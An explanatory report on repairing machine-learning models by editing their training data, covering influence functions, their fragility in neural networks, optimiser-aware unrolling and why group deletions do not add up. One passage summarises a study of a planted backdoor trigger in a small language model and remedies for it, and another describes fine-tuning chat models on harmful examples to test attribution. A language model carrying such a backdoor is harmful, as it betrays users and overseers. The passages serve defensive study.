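# How fixing a model by editing its training data can introduce new errors

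## How changing training examples is used to fix a model's errors

Machine-learning models learn their behaviour from examples. A spam filter learns from emails that people have marked as spam or legitimate, and a chatbot learns from web text and then from sample conversations. When a model makes a mistake, its developers can look for the examples that seem to have caused it, change them, and train the model again. A data edit is a change to training data that aims to correct a model's error. Statisticians in the 1970s were already measuring how much single data points affected a fitted model, and developers now study much the same question in language models trained on trillions of words.

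Editing the training data often fixes a model's error. However, some edits leave the error in place, and others fix it but introduce a new one that nobody had thought to test for.

### The repair loop

In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) trained a classifier to predict whether a diabetic patient would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days, using the records of about 20,000 patients with 127 features each. The data included 24 children under ten, of whom 3 had been readmitted. Koh and Liang deliberately removed 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, leaving 4 children, 3 of them readmitted. The resulting classifier misclassified many of the children in the test set.

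The loss measures how badly a model does on one example. For a classifier, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The training loss is the average over the training set, and training searches for parameter values that make it small. To do this, it uses the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly.

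A repair begins with a query, which is the error or set of errors to be explained. In Koh and Liang's example, the query was one child whom the model had misclassified. Training data attribution then scores the training examples by how much each contributed to the query. Koh and Liang scored every patient in the training data, and the four children were 30 to 40 times as influential as anyone else. Reading the model's coefficients would not have found them, since 14 other features had larger coefficients than the one marking a child. A developer then inspects and edits the top-ranked examples, retrains the model, and tests it both on the query and on inputs that the old model handled correctly.

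Training a model again can mean retraining or fine-tuning it. Retraining starts over from a state before the model saw the data in question. Fine-tuning continues from the finished model with a further, usually much smaller, set of examples. Fine-tuning takes less compute, but a deleted example has already influenced the finished model's parameters, so truly removing its influence requires retraining.

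The score estimates only how the loss on the query would change if this example counted slightly more in training. Influence functions, the method Koh and Liang used, compute this estimate from gradients and the curvature of the training loss, without retraining. Deleting one of *n* examples lowers its weight by 1/*n*, so the predicted loss shift (the loss on the query after the edit minus the loss before) is the influence estimate divided by *n*, with its sign reversed. For example, if the estimate is +2,000 in a set of 20,000 examples, the predicted loss shift is −0.1.

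Papers use different sign conventions for influence estimates, and a developer who mixes them up can delete examples from the wrong end of the list. This report uses the convention stated in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025). A positive estimate means that giving the example more weight raises the loss on the query, so the example is harmful to the query and deleting it should help. A negative estimate means the example is helpful. Under this convention, the three readmitted children had large positive estimates and the fourth child had a large negative one, although Koh and Liang reported the negated score and so reversed the signs. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores the effect on the likelihood of a chosen behaviour instead of on a loss, so a positive score there means the example strengthens the behaviour.

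Even under a single sign convention, positive and negative scores can cancel. If the query is a set of errors, a training example that helps on some and harms on others can have a total score near zero and look irrelevant. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides, 2025) warns that this kind of cancellation makes some common scoring signals misleading.

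### Five kinds of data edit

After identifying the four children, developers still have to decide how to change the training data. They can delete, reweight, relabel or rewrite examples, or add new ones, and each choice leads to a different outcome in the hospital case. Koh and Liang only diagnosed the error, so what follows is reasoning about their data, not an experimental result.

Deleting the three harmful examples would leave only one child, who was not readmitted. The retrained model might then miss the one child in eight who is readmitted. Reweighting keeps the examples but changes how much each one counts, and deleting an example is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Counting the fourth child 21 times would restore the original balance of 3 to 21, but it would also count that child's other 126 features 21 times. Relabelling the three as "not readmitted" would probably remove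 the error, but the current labels are correct, so the new ones would be false.

Rewriting changes the content of an example, such as by blanking out the age in a patient record. In supervised fine-tuning, where a language model trains on example prompts and responses, rewriting usually means keeping the prompt and replacing the response, as Luo and colleagues do.

The right edit in the hospital case is to put back the twenty missing children or add others like them. Attribution could not have identified this fix directly, because it ranks only the examples in the training set, and the error came from examples that were missing. Somebody had to look at the four children and notice who was absent. In language models, the added examples are often new ones aimed at a diagnosed confusion. *Programming with Data* (2026) describes a loop that generates examples contrasting a confused concept with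 its neighbours, mixes them with a sample of the original data so that the model retains what it had learned, and retrains from the same starting checkpoint (a saved state of the model).

### The 2017 label-repair experiment

The best-known early demonstration of such a repair comes from the same paper by Koh and Liang. They took a spam dataset with 4,147 training emails and 1,035 test emails and flipped the labels of a random 10% (about 415) of the training emails. The model was logistic regression on a bag of words, which records the words in an email but not their order. Koh and Liang then simulated a person going through the training emails and correcting each flipped label, and varied the order in which the person checked the emails.

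In an experiment where some email labels were flipped, each email was ranked by its self-influence, which is the predicted rise in the loss on that email if it were removed from the training set. The ranking used no test examples. A large value suggests that the model fits the label mainly because that email is in the training set. Other emails usually support a correct label, so removing the email changes the loss little. Across 40 repeats, each with different labels flipped, checking emails in order of self-influence, highest first, repaired the data with fewer checks than starting from the highest training loss or checking at random.

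Almost everything about this case is favourable. Logistic regression has a single best fit, as the theory behind influence functions assumes. The errors were all label errors, introduced deliberately and at random. There were only two classes, so the correct label was always the other one. Probably most important, the simulated inspector never made a mistake, so a bad ranking could lead it to check labels that were already correct but could not put a wrong label into the data.

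Later work shows how much these conditions mattered. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained image networks until they had fitted 99–100% of their wrong labels. They measured detection by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong label is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is guessing. On a dataset where people had mislabelled 40.2% of the images, self-influence reached only 0.73 to 0.75. As a network fits an example, the example's loss and gradient shrink, and so does its self-influence. Human errors were also harder to find than random ones. In one network, self-influence scored 0.84 on a dataset with 17.2% human errors and 0.91 on a dataset with 20% random errors.

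Li and colleagues' own method uses the pattern of an example's gradient but not its size, and it scored above 0.95 on the 40.2% set. They then removed every example it flagged, with no human check, and retrained. Test accuracy rose in all 22 noisy settings, by 11.5 points on average. As a control, removing the same number of random examples changed accuracy by between −1.7 and +1.8 points. This is strong evidence that a data edit can work well beyond the 2017 setting, at least when the fault is a wrong label. However, the method's suggested replacement was the true class for only 73% of the wrong labels in the median setting, so automatic relabelling would have replaced many wrong labels with other wrong labels.

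Developers of large language models often change training data to fix errors without estimating how individual examples influence the model. *No Second Run* (2026), from the developers SII and Xinxu AI, describes a pilot model that answered a request for a dinner recommendation with an invented multiple-choice question about whether a sentence made sense. Software agents wrote a detector for the pattern, ran it over all 1,053 subsets of the training data, and traced the fault to a poorly filtered part of a public question-and-answer collection. People chose which leads to pursue and approved the fix, a stricter filter, before the developers evaluated the model again. At the same amount of training, the average benchmark score rose from 47.78 in the first pilot to 56.83 in the main run. But the data and the training recipe changed together, so these figures don't isolate the effect of any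 single edit.

### Why developers edit the data

A developer could instead block the bad output or change the model's parameters directly. Output filters and extra instructions are quick, and sometimes they are the only option. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. After the release of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the habit largely to a reward signal that favoured creature metaphors. The signal was meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. OpenAI removed it and filtered training data containing creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so for that model OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt in its coding tool.

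The usual objection to such patches is that they leave the cause of the error in the model. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) give the example of Google Photos, which labelled Black users as apes. Google eventually "fixed" this by switching off the recognition of primates. A patch also has to be applied everywhere people use the model, whereas a correction to the model itself stays with it.

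*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares two remedies for a planted trigger word that makes a small language model misbehave. Deleting the word from incoming prompts lowered the attack's success rate to 0.05 on average, compared with 0.10 for editing the weights, and did not reduce accuracy on normal inputs. If a fault has a known, narrow trigger, filtering prompts may be the better fix.

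Editing a model's weights directly avoids the expense of retraining, but the results are mixed. Locate-then-edit methods find the parameters that seem to store a fact and overwrite them. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports that repeated edits can erode a model's basic command of language. The damage depends on the method. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) describes tests in which an editor called ROME had lost all its earlier edits after 25 in a row and was disturbing unrelated facts, while MEMIT, which was designed for many edits, showed no such collapse.

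The broadest comparison, *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025), tested 16 methods of repairing image classifiers on five datasets. Methods that work on the whole model, most of which select or augment data and then retrain the model, corrected 14.82% of the errors on average. Methods that adjust chosen neurons corrected 7.32%, and those that adjust chosen layers corrected 5.99%. The whole-model methods also caused the most negative flips, which are inputs that the original model got right and the repaired model gets wrong. These made up 1.94% of the test inputs for whole-model methods, compared with 1.72% for methods that adjust neurons and 0.94% for those that adjust layers.

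These percentages have different bases, so they can't be compared directly. In a classifier that is right 86% of the time, correcting 14.82% of the errors repairs about 2.1% of all inputs, barely more than the 1.94% that become wrong. Average accuracy therefore rose by only 0.17%. Editing the data is arguably more likely to address the cause of an error, but this evidence suggests that it isn't the less disruptive option.

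### Where new errors enter

An attribution score describes how a training example affected an existing model, but editing the data and retraining produces a different model. The benefit of an edit is therefore a prediction until the new model can be tested. Biderman and colleagues note that researchers often confuse how an example affected one particular trained model with what would happen if the data were reshuffled and the model retrained.

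The predicted change in loss can be wrong. Zhu and Cangelosi trained image models on random halves of their data and compared the results with the predictions of influence estimates. The rank correlation was between 0.43 and 0.50, which is useful for choosing which examples to inspect but weak support for deleting them without inspection. Luo and colleagues found that deleting or upweighting selected examples sometimes moved language models' behaviour in the opposite direction to the prediction. An edit based on a wrong estimate may remove examples that another behaviour depended on.

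Errors also enter when the retrieved examples share only an artifact with the query, meaning an incidental feature that accompanies a behaviour without being a valid reason for it. In a mild case, OpenAI searched for creature words and found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit as goblins, but that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A filter that treated every animal alike would have removed ordinary text about frogs without further reducing the mentions of goblins. People inspecting the examples could catch the difference because it is easy to see why a sentence mentions a frog. They may miss it when there are thousands of retrieved examples and the artifact is less visible.

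Even when developers diagnose an error correctly, the edited data may teach the model something they didn't intend. Behavior trained in one setting can spread to others. OpenAI rewarded creature metaphors only under the Nerdy personality, yet mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without it. Corrections can spread in the same way. Models that write radiology reports sometimes describe a change since an earlier scan that they never received, and one remedy is to filter or rewrite the training reports to remove such comparisons. *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering* (2026), which proposes a competing remedy, argues that a model retrained on those reports can no longer compare two scans even when it has both.

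## Why influence estimates mispredict the effect of an edit

The most reliable way to measure the effect of deleting a training example is to delete it and retrain the model. The resulting change is called the leave-one-out effect, and measuring it for every example in a set of 20,000 would take 20,000 training runs. Influence functions instead estimate the effect with a calculation on the trained model. The estimate is nearly exact for simple models, such as the logistic regression in Koh and Liang's spam experiment. For neural networks, it often mispredicts the change in loss, mostly because of assumptions in the calculation.

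### From a change in weight to a change in loss

Write θ for the model's parameters, L(z, θ) for the loss on a training example z, J(θ) for the training loss over all *n* examples, and θ\* for the parameters that minimise it. Now give z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises

J(θ) + ε L(z, θ).

The best parameters now depend on ε, so call them θ(ε). The gradient is zero at a minimum, which means that

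∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0,

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the parameters. Differentiating this equation with respect to ε and then setting ε to zero gives

H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ\*) = 0, and so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ\*).

H is the Hessian of the training loss J, the matrix of its second derivatives. It describes the curvature of the loss, or how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. Extra weight on z moves the parameters in a direction that lowers the loss on z. The inverse, H⁻¹, makes that move small in directions of high curvature, where the rest of the data tightly constrains the parameters.

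The last step goes from the parameters to the query q. By the chain rule, the loss on q changes at the rate

influence estimate = ∇L(q, θ\*)ᵀ dθ/dε = −∇L(q, θ\*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ\*),

where ᵀ means that the two vectors multiply to give a single number. Multiplying this rate by ε = −1/*n*, which corresponds to deleting z, gives the predicted loss shift.

A one-parameter model shows how an influence estimate can get the size of an effect wrong. The model predicts the same number θ every time, its loss is half the squared error, and its training values are 1, 2, 3 and 6. Training gives the mean, θ\* = 3, and H is 1. For a query value of 2, the loss is 0.5. The gradient is 1 for the query and −3 for the training value 6, so the influence estimate is +3 and the predicted change in loss from deleting the 6 is −0.75. Deleting it moves the mean to 2 and the loss to zero, a change of −0.5. The estimate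 has the right sign but is 50% too large because it is linear and the true loss is curved. In a set of 4,000 examples, one deletion changes the weights a thousand times less, and this error almost disappears.

### Approximating the curvature

H has a row and a column for every parameter. *FASTIF* (Guo, Rajani and colleagues, 2020) used a version of the language model BERT with 14.7 million trainable parameters, for which H would have about 216 trillion entries. Software therefore avoids constructing H in full. A common solver starts from the query's gradient and improves its estimate of H⁻¹∇L(q, θ\*) over many rounds, using random samples of the training data.

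Finding the most influential of 390,000 training examples for one query took more than two hours. Guo and colleagues cut this to about a minute and a half on four processors, largely by scoring only a shortlist of the 1,000 training examples most similar to the query. But even a shortlist of 5,000 contained only about 20% of the examples that the full calculation ranked as most influential, and one of 50,000 contained about 60%.

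Another approach is to simplify H. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) treats each layer separately and approximates its curvature using two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. Approximations like this have made it possible to apply influence functions to language models with 52 billion parameters, as *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) describes.

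The option that takes the least compute is to leave out H and take the dot product of the two gradients. This measure, called gradient similarity, treats the loss as equally curved in every direction. TracIn, a widely used method, adds up these products over checkpoints saved during training.

### The fragility result of 2020

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence estimates with actual retraining on networks of increasing size. For a tiny network trained on measurements of iris flowers, where they could compute H exactly, the rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values, and 0.51 without it. On handwritten digits, for the test image with the highest loss, the correlation was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters and 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much deeper network.

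The correlation also depended on the test image, ranging from 0.38 to 0.92 for one small network. A developer therefore can't assume that a method that explained one error will explain another.

On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, Basu and colleagues found a correlation below 0.15 between the estimated and measured effects for both test images they tried. Part of the problem was that the effect of removing one image in 1.2 million is hard to measure, even by retraining, because the loss also changes with the amount of training. Just training the same model for two more passes through the full data lowered the loss on one of the test images by 0.679.

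### Why retraining ends somewhere else

The derivation of influence functions assumes that the training loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters meets the first condition because its loss surface is bowl-shaped. A neural network's loss usually has many minima, and where training ends depends on where it starts. Retraining from scratch can therefore produce parameters far from the old model's, whereas an influence function describes only a small step away from them.

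Developers also tend to stop training early, to save compute or avoid overfitting. If they then remove an example and train further, some of the change in the model comes from the extra training rather than the removal.

The formula also needs H to have an inverse. According to *Steering by Influence* (2026), H in modern networks is singular or indefinite, so the loss surface is flat in some directions or curves downward in others. The usual remedy is to replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix, a related matrix with no downward curvature for common losses, and to apply damping, which adds a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction. Damping acts as a penalty on moving away from the current parameters, so a damped estimate describes a model that stays closer to the old one than a retrained model would.

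Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured how much each of these departures matters. In the neural networks they tested, most of the mismatch came from the different starting point, the damping and the unfinished training. The straight-line approximation and the solver contributed much less. They then defined the quantity that influence functions do estimate well, the proximal Bregman response function. It gives the parameters θ that minimise

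(1/*n*) Σ D(θ, θₛ) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θₛ‖²,

where θₛ stands for the parameters of the current model and ε is now the amount of weight taken away from z. The D terms penalise changes to the model's predictions on the training data, the middle term rewards a higher loss on z, and the last term penalises movement of the parameters. Put simply, the model forgets z and otherwise stays much as it was.

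For a small network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between influence estimates and the actual change in test loss was −0.55 for retraining from the original starting point, 0.22 for retraining from the finished model, and 0.98 for the proximal Bregman response function. For ResNet-20, the figures were 0.09, 0.02 and 0.81. Each experiment used only 20 deletions, so the low correlations are rough, but they are clearly lower than those for the proximal Bregman response function.

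Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are not fragile and that people have been wrongly comparing them with the leave-one-out effect, which is the change from retraining without an example. This defence is fair when the aim is to find mislabelled examples for a person to check, but it helps less with a data edit, because a developer who deletes an example and retrains gets the leave-one-out effect. Researchers have largely accepted the diagnosis. For example, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the original formula as performing poorly in practice and presents the version by Bae and colleagues as a response.

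### Influence fades as training continues

*Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) examines five assumptions behind influence functions and finds ways around four of them.

- **Convexity.** The usual derivation needs a bowl-shaped loss. They proved that the same formula holds near a finished model without one, provided H has an inverse.
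- **An invertible Hessian.** In their image network, the most negative curvature was about −5, while the regularisation was around 0.0001, far too small to cancel it. Their remedy is to use only the directions with the strongest curvature.
- **A training path that can be ignored.** The formula identifies a point near the old model, but nothing guarantees that retraining will arrive there. Following the path of training avoids this problem.
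- **A path whose steps simply add up.** TracIn follows the path but treats each step's contribution as independent. Removing an example at step 10 changes the parameters at step 11 and therefore every later gradient. They derived the missing term.
- **A small change that stays small.** They found no way around this one.

The last assumption fails because two training runs that differ by one slightly reweighted example can drift apart. Schioppa and colleagues proved that the distance between their parameters is at most

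C ε S (1 + e^(2AS)),

where S is the sum of the learning rates (the step sizes) over all steps, and C and A are constants that depend on the loss. The exponential makes this look like a pessimistic worst case. But when they gave 16 examples extra weight and continued training, the distance did grow exponentially.

They then tested how this affects predictions, using a BERT model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative and a ResNet that classifies small images. Starting from a saved checkpoint, they reduced the weight of one training example, continued training, and recorded the loss shift on 16 test examples after each step. They did this separately for each of 32 training examples. For BERT, the correlation between influence estimates and loss shifts was high after a few steps and then fell quickly to around zero. For ResNet, it peaked at about 0.3 and faded more slowly. Every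 run used the same batches in the same order, so random variation between runs can't explain the fading.

Influence estimates are most accurate for the first few training steps after an edit. This is a problem for the repair loop, because a developer who retrains from scratch may take many thousands of steps.

### Correcting an error in a few steps

If influence estimates hold for only a few steps, a developer can try to fix the error within those steps. Schioppa and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. In the first, they took the 50 training examples that most supported a wrong prediction, relabelled them with the correct answer for the query, and fine-tuned on them for at most 50 steps. In the second, they fine-tuned on the 50 examples that most opposed the wrong prediction, with their labels unchanged. As a baseline, they relabelled randomly chosen examples that shared the wrongly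 predicted label.

On the film reviews, both methods corrected far more errors than the baseline. On the images, relabelling raised the success rate by only 2% on average, and using opposing examples did not work, because only 54% of the retrieved examples had the label that the query needed. The paper notes that this weaker result is consistent with the weaker predictions for ResNet. As in the hospital case, relabelling can also put false labels into the data.

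Schioppa and colleagues checked for side effects by counting how many predictions stayed the same after each correction on a fixed set of 50 held-out test examples. This is a coarse test. If a correction changed 1% of all predictions, a random sample of 50 would show no change about 60% of the time. The count also doesn't distinguish newly correct predictions from newly wrong ones, or inputs that resemble the query from unrelated ones. They warn that the procedure could introduce new errors, because the estimates predict changes in loss poorly or because the model overfits to artifacts in the retrieved examples.

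Guo and colleagues had used a similar method to correct a whole class of errors. Their model, trained on the MultiNLI dataset, judged whether one sentence follows from another. They tested it on HANS, a dataset designed to detect models that rely on shortcuts such as shared words. In each of ten rounds, they picked ten HANS examples, found training examples helpful to those ten, and took one gradient step on the training examples they found. Accuracy on HANS rose by more than 5.8 points on average, about 2.5 points more than it did with fine-tuning on the HANS examples directly.

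The gain was uneven. On the part of HANS that tests for shared words, the loss improved but accuracy did not. On a separate task with Amazon reviews, fine-tuning on helpful examples made little difference. Guo and colleagues report accuracy on the datasets where they wanted the model to improve, but not on MultiNLI after the fix, so we can't tell from their results whether the model got worse at its original task.

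### Following the training run

Another way to improve the estimates is unrolled differentiation, which tracks how a small change in one example's weight affects the parameters after every training step. Each step multiplies the existing change by (I − ηH), where I is the identity matrix, η is the learning rate and H is the Hessian of the loss, and adds a new contribution if the example is in the current batch. In directions where the loss curves downward, the multiplication enlarges the change, which is one way for a tiny edit to have a large effect. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, note that unrolling tends to work better than influence functions in experiments but takes more computation. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate unrolling when training runs for long enough.

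Unrolling has to match the optimiser used in training, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. Existing methods assumed plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the parameters in proportion to the current gradient. Most modern models are trained with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and uses the average of the squares to scale each parameter's step. Removing an example changes these averages, which changes later steps.

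In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) derived a version for AdamW and compared it with the SGD version on models trained with AdamW. The table shows the rank correlation between each method's estimates and the measured effects for some of the paper's settings.

| Model | Learning rate | SGD version | AdamW version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
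| Small image network | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Matching the optimiser helped in every setting, and so did a lower learning rate. Larger steps move the parameters further from the point where the linear approximation was made, and the errors accumulate over the remaining steps. For examples used in the last few steps of training, the AdamW version ranked those within a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested. The effect of editing late fine-tuning data is therefore probably easier to predict than the effect of editing data the model saw early on.

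These are still favourable conditions. According to the settings Deng and colleagues list, every run in the table lasted fewer than 100 steps, and the Llama run ended before its learning rate had finished warming up. They measured the true effect of an example by dropping it from a single update and replaying the rest of the run with the same batches. When training makes one pass through the data, this is the same as deleting the example and changing nothing else. GPT-2 was trained for three passes, so its figures describe the effect of removing one of an example's three appearances. An ordinary retraining run would also shuffle the data differently.

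In its full form, the method stores a matrix whose number of entries is three times the square of the number of parameters, or 3 × 10¹⁸ for a model with a billion parameters. Deng and colleagues therefore use random subsets of the parameters and, for the language models, average over ten subsets. Even then, the AdamW version needs about three times the memory and computation of the SGD version.

Deng and colleagues' most useful result for repairs may be a formula that estimates the error of each prediction without retraining. In small image networks, its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual error in the predicted parameter change. If the formula also holds for larger models, a developer could use it to decide which influence estimates to distrust. Deng and colleagues did not test MAGIC, a 2025 method that also differentiates through training and that its developers,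 Ilyas and Engstrom, describe as near-optimal.

### Random seeds

Following one training run more closely doesn't show what another run would do, because two runs on identical data can produce different models. Training usually starts from random parameters and takes the data in random order, both set by a number called the seed. *f-INE* (2025) shows that influence functions, TracIn and a third method, TRAK, all give inconsistent scores when only the order of the data changes.

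Random variation between training runs can easily hide the effect of one example. Suppose the loss on a query varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05, and deleting an example lowers it by 0.01 on average. To make that difference twice its standard error, a developer would need about 200 runs with the example and 200 without it. A single retrained model that gets the query right is therefore weak evidence that the edit caused the correct answer.

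Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose predicting how an edit changes the distribution of results across seeds. In a small regression task, removing one data point changed the average prediction the most, while removing another changed the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. An ordinary influence estimate would rank the second point as unimportant, even though deleting it would make the model less dependable.

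### Results on language models

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two chat models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Mistral, on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones. For harmful responses from the fine-tuned models, they checked how often different methods ranked one of those 20 first among the training examples. When half the data was harmful, three gradient-based methods succeeded 82.5–95% of the time. When 8% was harmful, they succeeded 0.1–7.3% of the time for Llama 2, no better than picking at random, and 10–21% for Mistral. Comparing the models' internal representations of the texts succeeded at least 96% of the time.

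This test measures whether a method retrieves examples of the expected kind, not whether it predicts changes in loss. It favors comparing representations, since harmful requests resemble one another. Li, Zhao and colleagues also ran a more direct test, fine-tuning new models on the examples each method selected. Models trained on examples chosen by influence did worse than those trained on examples chosen by similarity on two of three datasets, and about equally well on the third.

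One suggested explanation is that the damping term added to the Hessian can outweigh the curvature, which reduces a compute-intensive estimate to gradient similarity. This fits experiments in which methods with and without the Hessian often scored similarly. Another explanation is that changes in a model's parameters don't reflect changes in its behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless or harmful data moved Llama 2's parameters by the same distance, but only the harmful data made it comply with harmful requests. This second explanation is less convincing, because an influence estimate depends on the direction of the parameter change as well as its size.

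### What a wrong sign or a wrong size does to a repair

Most of the evidence so far consists of correlations, which measure how closely estimates and real effects rise and fall together, not how often the estimates have the wrong sign. If every estimate were too high by the same amount, the correlation would be perfect, yet some helpful examples would appear harmful.

If an influence estimate has the wrong sign, the edit works against the repair. With the signs reversed in Koh and Liang's hospital data, a developer would delete the one remaining child who had not been readmitted, leaving only the three who had. This would worsen the error and might cause the model to misclassify children it had previously classified correctly. The sign error can also come from the write-up rather than the estimate. Basu and colleagues give the correct formula for adding weight to an example, but they omit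 the minus sign when they apply it to removing one.

An error in the estimated size of an effect is harder to notice, because the loss on the query still moves in the right direction. Suppose a classifier with two classes gives the correct label a probability of 0.4, which is a loss of about 0.92. To correct the error, the probability has to rise above 0.5, which means the loss has to fall below 0.69. If deleting each suspect example is predicted to lower the loss by 0.03, deleting eight should be enough. If the real effects are half that size, the probability rises only to 0.45 and the answer is still wrong. The developer would then need to delete 15 examples, even if their effects added up, and each further deletion removes data that other predictions may depend on.

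If all the influence estimates are wrong by the same factor, they still rank the examples correctly, and the developer only misjudges how many to delete. If the factor differs between examples, the ranking is wrong too, and some of the deleted examples will have had little to do with the error.

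## Why edits to many examples do not add up

Repairs usually change hundreds or thousands of examples at once. Attribution methods score the examples one at a time, and developers estimate the effect of the whole edit by adding up the scores. For a set S of deleted examples, the predicted loss shift is

−(1/*n*) × (the sum of the influence estimates of the examples in S).

A developer who has scored every example once only has to add up the scores to predict the effect of deleting any group of examples. But this assumes that deleting one example doesn't change the effect of deleting another, which is often wrong even when every score is accurate.

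Influence scores can still find groups of examples that matter. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) describes language models retrained without the sentences that most influenced their performance on a grammatical rule, not counting sentences that showed the rule directly. In all 75 comparisons, accuracy fell more than it did when a matched random group was deleted. This is good evidence that the groups were relevant, but a developer planning a repair also needs to know how large the effect will be and whether the repair could overshoot.

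### A worked example with ten numbers

Suppose another model predicts the mean of its training data, and its loss is the squared error. The data are eight 0s and two 5s, so it predicts 1. For a query with a target of 0.6, the loss is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. The two 5s pull the prediction above the target, so deleting them seems like a sensible repair.

The influence function predicts that deleting a 5 lowers the prediction by 0.4, which is the distance from the 5 to the mean, divided by ten. Adding the effects for both 5s gives a predicted drop of 0.8. At a prediction of 1, the loss changes by 0.8 for each unit of change in the prediction, so the predicted change in loss is 0.8 × (−0.8) = −0.64. That would take the loss from 0.16 to −0.48, which is impossible for a squared loss. When the model is retrained without both 5s, it predicts 0 and its loss rises to 0.36. Deleting just one 5 would have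 removed almost all the loss, giving a prediction of 0.556 and a loss of about 0.002.

The estimate is wrong for two reasons. First, it puts the change in the parameter at −0.8, when the actual change is −1. After the first 5 is deleted, the second is further from the mean and is one of only nine numbers, so deleting it has a larger effect. Second, the estimate treats the loss as a straight line, when the true loss falls until the prediction reaches 0.6 and then rises. The table shows the change in loss after correcting each error separately and after correcting both.

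| Change in the prediction | Loss treated as a straight line | True loss |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 (influence estimate) | −0.64 | 0 |
| −1 (retraining) | −0.80 | +0.20 |

A developer would have to correct both the parameter change and the loss to see that the edit does harm. Correcting only the parameter change makes the forecast even more optimistic, and correcting only the loss gives a shift of zero, because 0.2 and 1 are equally far from the target.

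Researchers have proposed corrections for each. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) adds a second-order term to the estimated parameter change, which improved the correlation with retraining for linear models. In the ten-number example, such a term changes −0.8 to −0.96. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ordinary parameter change and adds the curvature of the loss on the query. This gives an extra term for every pair of deleted examples, which is positive when the two deletions move the model in similar directions. In the same example, the extra terms add up to +0.64, which gives the zero in the table.

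Heo and colleagues compared these estimates with retraining from scratch on six combinations of dataset and model, using groups of similar examples. Their correction raised the rank correlation in every case, by up to 0.67. The second-order parameter term was unstable, and adding it to their own estimate either changed the results little or made them much worse.

### Redundancy, masking and cancellation

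When many training examples teach the same thing, deleting one changes very little because the others still teach it. Each example can then have a low score even though the group causes the error. This effect is most extreme when most of the dataset teaches the behaviour.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, give an exact formula for duplicates in linear regression. It uses an example's leverage, *h*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the model's prediction for that example depends on the example's own label. If the data contain *c* copies of an example, deleting all of them changes a prediction by

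*c*(1 − *h*) / (1 − *ch*)

times as much as deleting one. In the ten-number example, *h* is 0.1 and *c* is 2, so the ratio is 2.25. Deleting one 5 moves the prediction by −0.444, and 2.25 times that is −1. For ten copies with a leverage of 0.09 each, the ratio is 91. A developer who tested the deletion of one copy and multiplied by ten would be wrong by a factor of about nine.

Outliers can hide one another in the same way, an effect statisticians call masking. In *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) fitted a line to 1,000 points with a downward trend and 10 outliers far to the right. The slope was 0.52 with the outliers and −0.99 without them. They tried to find ten points whose deletion would make the slope negative. Two methods that add up individual effects each chose a mixture of outliers and ordinary points, and deleting those points left the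 slope positive. One method used the exact effect of deleting each point on its own, so its failure came from adding the effects together.

Masking can happen with just two outliers. Suppose a line fitted through the origin has a slope of −1, and the squared *x* values in its data sum to 1,000. Adding two points at (100, 100) changes the slope to 0.90. Deleting either point lowers it only to 0.82, while deleting both returns it to −1.

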